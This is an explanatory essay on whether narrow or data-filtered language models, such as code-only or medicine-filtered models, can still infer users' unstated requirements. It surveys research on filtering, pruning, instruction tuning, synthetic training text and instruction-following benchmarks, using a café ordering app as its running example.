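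Such mistakes could matter to the café owner. Articles about how restaurants coped with the pandemic might explain why a shop wants orders by phone, a pickup shelf and a limit on the number of people inside. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* may have removed some of these articles, but a general corpus has plenty of other text about restaurants, much more than programming text has.

#### Code that describes the outside world

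Source code contains information about other subjects too. A hospital's billing program may have variables called `patient_id` and `diagnosis_code`, along with comments on which treatments an insurer covers. A developer who wants to remove medicine has to either discard this file, including its code for adding up an invoice, or keep some medical information. Replacing only the medical words would preserve more of the file, but the model would then learn from a program with parts missing.

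For a coding model, the same leakage is useful. The source code of a café's till program might have a function called `split_bill` and a comment explaining that regular customers sometimes pay at the end of the week. Small traces like these can teach a model something. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English pages that occasionally quoted it. So a filter that keeps only code doesn't remove all knowledge of cafés. But code mostly records requirements that somebody has already noticed and implemented, so it is a poorer source for the complaints of people whose software doesn't do what they need.

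#### Two kinds of list

A developer who removes one subject needs a description of that subject. O'Brien and colleagues could build theirs from 24,453 papers that specialists had assembled. They didn't need to describe unrelated subjects such as beekeeping, because text about those stayed in the corpus by default.

A developer who keeps only one subject has to think of every other field that might matter. Text about cafés, clinics and warehouses is easy to add back, but the model will be less helpful to a beekeeper who wants an app to track hives if nobody thought of beekeeping. Nobody can list every relevant field in advance, because people keep finding new uses for software, such as the automated potato plot. Releasing separate models for separate users makes each list shorter but doesn't remove the problem, because users' needs change. A café may start to sell honey, for example. The proposal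 to remove all knowledge of people would be even harder to carry out, because people wrote or arranged almost everything in the corpus.

#### Removal is not always permanent

O'Brien and colleagues found that a model that never learned a subject may still be able to use facts about it given in the prompt. Glarou and Jaggi found that models can also relearn a removed subject from little text, even after extra training designed to prevent this. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) likewise reports that filtering delays a model's learning of a subject, but that the model then learns it from a few per cent of the text it would otherwise have needed.

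These findings are a problem for people who rely on filtering for safety, but they are encouraging for a developer who wants to repair a model that knows too little. However, the filtered models had learned from text on almost every other subject. A model trained only on code might need more help to understand a page about cafés, because it would also lack much of the everyday knowledge needed to follow it.

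### Would benchmarks reveal the damage?

When these researchers report no loss of general ability, they mostly mean that scores on a handful of benchmarks stayed about the same. The questions in these benchmarks state nearly everything the model needs to know, so a model could get worse at inferring what people leave out and still get the same scores.

Averages can also hide damage to a small share of requests. Suppose 2% of the questions in a test depend on the removed subject, and accuracy on these falls from 60% to 30%. The overall score drops by only 0.6 points. The average general scores of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models differed from one another by more than 2 points, so a drop this small would not stand out. But someone who works in the affected field would see the model fail on 70% of such questions.

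O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text "may impact model behavior in unpredictable ways beyond the scope of standard benchmarks". They also skipped the usual post-training on instructions because their tests didn't require a fluent assistant. This made sense for measuring knowledge, but it meant they didn't observe how their filtered models would handle ordinary requests.

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after training, gives another reason for caution. *PreUnlearn* (2026) cites work by Ko and colleagues (2025) showing that MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, can miss damage to knowledge that should have survived. Unlearning may cause damage that filtering doesn't, but these benchmarks could also miss damage from filtering.

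Rathi and Radford came closer to testing how models handle requests. They gave their chat models about 3,000 written instructions on non-medical subjects and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. The filtered models did very slightly worse, but this was a single training run, so the difference could be due to chance. The instructions were also fairly complete, and the judge rated whether answers were relevant, coherent and correct, not whether they met requirements the user had left unsaid.

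Their printed answers to health questions are more revealing. When asked "How can you tell the difference between a cold and Covid?", the unfiltered model compared symptoms, but all three filtered models answered as if "cold" meant low temperature. One wrote that a cold typically occurs below 40°F. This is presumably because their training data contained far more text about cold weather than about having a cold. Few people asking this question would think to specify that they meant the illness.

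This is one question, asked of small models about the subject their filters had removed. It doesn't show that removing medicine makes a model misread requests about anything else. But users of a model with a hazard filter will rarely need the missing subject, while a user of a narrow coding model may work every day in a subject the model lacks. For that user, the equivalent of "cold" might be "tab", which means an unpaid bill in a café but usually means the Tab key or part of a browser window in programming text.

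## Can a narrow model gain or keep an understanding of its users by other means?

A developer may be able to keep a coding model from mistaking a café's "tab" for a key on the keyboard. The developer could shrink a general model, train the narrow model to handle requests, or add text about everyday life to its training data. Someone could also supply the missing knowledge while the model is in use. These remedies differ in who bears the expense, how large it is, and how researchers have tested them.

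| Remedy | Main extra cost | What researchers have measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shrink a general model | Somebody must train the general model first | Prediction of Python text |
| Add exercises and instructions to continued pretraining | Preparing the exercises and instructions | Answers to specialist questions |
| Train the model on requests and answers | From a few hundred examples to billions of tokens | Quality of answers, and obedience to stated rules |
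| Add artificial text about everyday life | A larger model must write billions of tokens | Common-sense questions |
| Supply details at the time of use | The user's time, or more computing for each request | Success with full and partial instructions |

Only the last row includes tests of unstated requirements, and most of the models in those tests were general ones.

### Train broadly, then narrow

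Pruning shrinks a trained network by removing parts of it, such as neurons, the small units that make up its layers. This usually makes the model worse, so the developer then trains what is left on the chosen subject, which is called recovery training. To decide which neurons to remove, the developer can switch each one off and see how much the loss on Python text changes. That takes too long for a large model, so Michaud and colleagues estimated the change from the weights attached to each neuron:

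score = | g₁ × (−w₁) + g₂ × (−w₂) + … |

Each w is a weight, and each g is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. A neuron with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and rates of 0.3 and 0.1 scores |−0.15 + 0.02| = 0.13. The neurons with the lowest scores are removed first.

Distillation trains a new, smaller model to match a larger model's predictions. Suppose a Python file contains the name `total_bill`. Ordinary training teaches the small model only that `bill` came after `total_`. The larger model might give `bill` a probability of 60%, `price` 25% and `tax` 10%, so the small model also learns which other endings would have made sense.

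Michaud and colleagues compared three ways of making a small model for Python. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and gave it recovery training. They also trained models from scratch and distilled others from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For a given size and amount of Python text, the pruned models predicted Python much better than the others. Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative, partly because they did not adjust the training settings for each model size.

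The comparison also leaves out the compute used for Llama's original training, so, as with Code Llama, it doesn't show that broad training is the better use of a fixed amount of compute.

After a moderate amount of recovery training, models with randomly removed neurons did about as well as those that had lost the lowest-scoring ones. There seems to be no separate set of "non-Python" neurons, at least none that this score can identify. A pruned model may therefore keep some of the general model's information about cafés, though recovery training on Python does little to preserve it. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the pruned models only on predicting Python, so we don't know whether one could still infer what a café owner wants.

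The small networks trained on the parity task suggest what might survive. After being pruned to keep one skill, they could often partly recover a second, unrelated skill with a little more training, though this varied a lot between networks. The second skill did not come back in networks first trained with a penalty that pushes whole groups of weights toward zero. The penalty would therefore suit a developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology. Plain pruning would probably work better for keeping its knowledge of cafés, and the recovery training could include everyday requests.

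How far developers can narrow a model may depend on what its intelligence is made of. Michaud and colleagues suggest that if a general model consists of many mechanisms for separate tasks, developers should be able to transfer the ones they need into a smaller model. If its abilities come from a single unified algorithm, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be hard to build. In either case, a narrow model could have difficulty understanding requests, because a request can draw on almost any part of a general model's knowledge.

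### Continue on one subject without losing the ability to answer

A developer can continue a general model's pretraining on one subject instead of shrinking the model. This can make the model worse at answering questions even as it learns more about the subject. Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, trained an early Llama model with 7 billion parameters on medical abstracts, financial news or court opinions, then tested it on tasks from the same field. The table shows average scores after different kinds of training.

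| Further training | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Raw text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| General instructions | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Raw text and general instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
| Text with exercises | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| Text with exercises, and general instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

Cheng and colleagues write that raw text "drastically hurts" the model's ability to answer prompts. That seems too strong for these figures, since the average fell by 2.5 points in biomedicine and 1 point in finance, and it rose slightly in law. A version with 13 billion parameters lost 3.9 points in biomedicine.

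The models trained on raw text had still learned about their fields. After further training on each task, these models beat the original model in all three fields. So in biomedicine and finance, training on raw text had added knowledge of the subject but made the model worse at using that knowledge to answer questions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this happened because text from a single field contains too few kinds of questions and answers.

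Their remedy was to turn each document into reading-comprehension exercises, about two per document, using simple rules that look for patterns in the text. If "Therefore" joins two sentences, the rules can turn them into a question about cause and effect, and a document's title can become the answer to a request for a summary. This took little compute because it didn't require another language model.

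The general instructions were requests and answers on many subjects. In finance and law, they provided at least three-quarters of the total improvement without any specialist text.

In a later method, a language model with 7 billion parameters writes the exercises, about five for each document. Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Pre-Training*, used it to continue pretraining Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The average score rose from 53.6 to 61.3 in biomedicine and from 70.1 to 74.7 in finance. But general instructions alone raised the scores to 58.6 and 73.3, about two-thirds of each gain. Adding raw specialist text to the instructions didn't help, with scores of 58.4 and 72.0. For a company with a limited budget, varied practice at answering requests may help more than extra text on its subject.

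The same team also used such exercises when pretraining models from scratch on web text. On Social IQa, the questions about people's motives and reactions, the score rose from 44.6% to 47.2% for a model with 500 million parameters and from 47.9% to 49.2% for one with 1.3 billion. The smaller model got most of its gain, reaching 46.6%, when the team instead mixed in the existing question-and-answer datasets used to train the exercise writer.

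The specialist tests state the task in the prompt, so they show that exercises can restore a model's ability to use what it has learned, but not whether the model gets better at identifying what a prompt leaves out.

### Teach the model to take requests

A pretrained model often continues a request instead of answering it. If asked for a tiramisu recipe, it may produce a second request, for a cake recipe. Instruction tuning, a kind of post-training, corrects this by training the model on examples of requests with good answers.

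A broadly pretrained model needs little tuning to answer requests. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the roughly 1,000 examples in LIMA. They then tuned other copies on less suitable data and had a language model compare each copy's answers with those of the LIMA-tuned model on a wide range of requests. A copy as good as the LIMA-tuned model would win 50% of the time.

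| Tuning data | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.4% |
| LIMA's answers without the requests | 43.3% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% |
| Poems | 22.9% |
| Short Python problems | 16.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% |
| Chess games | 2.1% |

After tuning on only 374 Python problems, the model could give a sensible-looking answer to a question about how American states got their names. Hewitt and colleagues reached a 24.4% win rate with no tuning, by adjusting the model's predictions with three handwritten rules. The rules make the model more likely to stop as its answer gets longer, discourage repetition, and change the probabilities of 15 words.

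This works because the model learned during pretraining which answers go with which requests. Before tuning, Llama 2 gave the right answer a higher probability than the answer to another request in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% after tuning. A model pretrained only on code would have seen far fewer everyday requests and answers, so the same small amount of tuning might do much less for it. Hewitt and colleagues tested only broadly pretrained models.

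#### Artificial text about everyday life

A developer can give a small model everyday knowledge by training it on text written by a larger one. Microsoft did this with phi-1.5, which has the same size and design as the coding model phi-1. Li, Bubeck and colleagues added about 20 billion tokens of artificial text to phi-1's 7 billion tokens of training data (*Textbooks Are All You Need II*, 2023). The new text covered 20,000 topics, including science, daily activities and "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think.

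phi-1.5 could follow simple instructions and hold a basic conversation without any instruction tuning. Li and colleagues tentatively credit the exercises and answers in the artificial textbooks. It also scored 52.6% on Social IQa, ahead of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 48.0%. A model of phi-1.5's size trained only on filtered web pages and code scored 41.4%, so well-chosen artificial text can apparently teach a small model more about people than ordinary web pages do, at least for this test.

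The broader training may have weakened the model's coding. Li and colleagues describe phi-1.5's coding ability as "quite close" to phi-1's, but phi-1.5 solved 34.1% of HumanEval problems, while phi-1 solved 50.6%. Phi-1's final round of training, on coding exercises alone, may explain some of the gap. A version of phi-1.5 with filtered web text added solved 41.4%, although it also had twice as much training.

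This remedy still depends on broad training, because the larger model that writes the text needs knowledge of everyday life. The developer also has to choose the topics. Li and colleagues don't report whether phi-1.5 handled long or ungrammatical prompts better than phi-1, which had handled them poorly.

#### Reasoning and obedience

A model can learn about many subjects and still be bad at following instructions. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter phi-4 scored 63.0% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit rules such as a word limit. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model of the same size scored 78.7%. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, call this "a real weakness" and blame it partly on training data that focused on questions and reasoning.

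Missing subjects probably didn't cause the problem, because phi-4's developers noticed that their quality filter favored science and technology and added good pages on the arts, history, travel and entertainment. Post-training didn't fix the problem either. After phi-4 learned from example answers, it scored 66.2% on IFEval. Further training on preferred answers lowered this to 63.0%, while its scores in mathematics and coding rose.

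The model improved a great deal when Microsoft trained it to reason. *Phi-4-reasoning* learned from 1.4 million examples with long, step-by-step solutions, mainly in mathematics, coding and safety. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), this raised its IFEval score from 62.3% to 83.4%. A short round of reinforcement learning on mathematics alone brought it to 84.9%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which scores 91.5%, wrote the examples, so the new model may have picked up some of its skill at following instructions. For the safety examples, o3-mini also followed guidelines on understanding the user, so the training wasn't purely about reasoning.

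*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning training made models less likely to follow instructions. Its benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three rules, such as answering in Chinese or using no commas. The best of 23 reasoning models followed all the rules on only 50.7% of problems. The researchers also trained several Qwen models. These are their results for one with 7 billion parameters.

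| Training | Obeyed every rule | Average mathematics score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Worked solutions | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning that also rewards a set format | 14.5% | 24.8% |

The harm was clear for only one of the four models. The other three lost at most 2.5 points of obedience, or about ten problems out of 420, and one of them gained a point when the training rewarded a set format.

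The two results may differ because phi-4 had already been through instruction tuning, whereas Fu and colleagues started with models that had not. The teachers also differed, as Fu and colleagues took their worked solutions from QwQ-32B, which itself followed every MathIF rule on only 40% of problems. The choice of benchmark can't fully explain the difference, because Fu and colleagues also found that reasoning models scored lower on IFEval than ordinary assistants built from the same base.

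Models with high IFEval scores can also fail on variants of the same prompts. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports a stricter score based on ten variants of each prompt. The best open model fell from 92.1% to 71.0%, and the weakest from 58.0% to 22.2%. Phi-4-reasoning's improvement might therefore shrink if users worded the same requests differently.

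IFEval and MathIF test whether a model follows rules that the user has stated. A model could follow all of them and still put the café's newest order at the top of the queue.

#### Keeping vague requests in the training data

Developers who want a model to handle vague requests may need to stop filtering them out of its training data. phi-4's developers had a model answer each collected question several times and discarded questions whose answers were completely inconsistent, since these were probably too hard or ambiguous. They also had a model write instructions for existing code, and kept only those from which a model could closely reproduce the code. Both filters would remove a vague request such as "Make an app for my coffee shop."

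Removing ambiguous requests makes sense for checking answers in mathematics, but a developer could keep some and pair them with a useful question or with an answer that states its assumptions. That would give even a coding model practice at noticing when it doesn't know enough.

### Supply what is missing at the time of use

The simplest remedy is for the user to write a more detailed request. The strongest models in TiGanEval did far better when the instruction listed every requirement. But a user, like the owner of the shop that charged customers twice, may not know which requirements to list.

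A longer request is also harder to follow. In Fu and colleagues' tests, adding rules about the form of the answer made most models less accurate on math problems. A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 52.9% correct to 31.7%, while Qwen3-32B lost less than 3 points. Small models' scores didn't always fall this much, but a narrow model that handles long prompts poorly may gain little from a complete specification.

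Reminding a model of the rules can help it follow them. When Fu and colleagues repeated the rules just before the final answer, Qwen3-32B followed all of them on 59.3% of problems instead of 43.8%, but it got fewer problems right, 63.8% instead of 70.0%.

#### Looking things up and asking

A model can also read project documents or search the web. Critics of hazard filtering point out that a model with no knowledge of a dangerous subject could still look it up. The same ability would help a coding model, which could read about how cafés handle orders before writing any code. However, the model has to detect that it needs to look something up. If it takes "a cold" to mean low temperature, as the medically filtered models did, nothing obvious would prompt it to search.

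Clarifying questions have a similar limitation. Suppose p is the model's confidence in its reading of a request. Asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

If a wrong guess wastes an hour of the café owner's time and a question takes three minutes, the model should ask whenever its confidence is below 95%. In the earlier example, the model that knew mainly software was 78% sure that the owner wanted the newest order first. Guessing would waste about 13 minutes on average, so it should ask. But a model that had seen almost no text about queues might be 99% sure. By its own estimate, guessing would waste only 36 seconds on average, so it would go ahead and write the wrong program.

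A developer can get around this by making the model always ask certain questions, such as who will use the software and in what order they do their work. That would help with gaps the developer has foreseen, but the questions would annoy people who only want a bug fixed.

#### A general model as interpreter

A general model could do the interpreting instead. It would read the café owner's request, ask any questions, and write a precise task for a narrow model that does the coding.

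This could save a lot of computation, because an explanation is usually much shorter than a program. Suppose the general model has 400 billion parameters and processes 1,000 tokens, while the narrow one has 4 billion and processes 50,000. At two operations per parameter for each token, the pair needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations. The general model would need about 4.1 × 10¹⁶ to process all 51,000 tokens, or 34 times as many. The saving would be smaller if the general model used only some of its parameters for each token, or if it had to check the finished code.

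The protein-design projects at OpenAI and Anthropic are working examples of such a partnership. But the scientists set clear goals, so these projects are little evidence of how well a general model can pass on a vague request.

The handover is harder for software because writing code raises new questions. The general model might specify that the oldest order goes first but not what happens when a customer changes a drink. The narrow model then has to guess, as it would have done alone, unless it can recognize the gap and send a question back. In TiGanEval, making a model plan before it edited any code did not raise its success rate, so separating the two jobs may not be enough by itself.

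Pairing a narrow model with a general one also loses some of the benefits of a narrow model. The system still contains whatever dangerous knowledge the general model has. A company that wanted to keep everything on a laptop might have to send its requests to a server, although it could keep most of its source code private.

#### One base, several branches

Some researchers working on hazard filters have suggested that a developer could serve both ordinary users and specialists from one base model. The developer would pretrain the model on filtered text and turn it into an assistant for nearly everyone. It would then continue pretraining a second copy of the base model on the removed text, turn that copy into an assistant too, and offer it only to registered users such as biologists. The developer would pay for the expensive initial pretraining only once.

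A company could similarly make branches of a coding model for cafés, clinics and warehouses. But the base model in the original proposal lacks only one subject, whereas each branch of a base trained only on code would have to learn how people wait in line, pay and change their minds. It would probably take less training to keep everyday text in the shared base and leave only specialist subjects to the branches.

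The order of training matters too. The results from biomedicine and finance suggest that training a branch on raw specialist text could make it worse at answering requests, so the developer should add exercises or do the instruction tuning after the model has branched. Someone also has to choose the right branch for each user, which is easy for a registered biologist but harder for a business owner whose needs span several branches.
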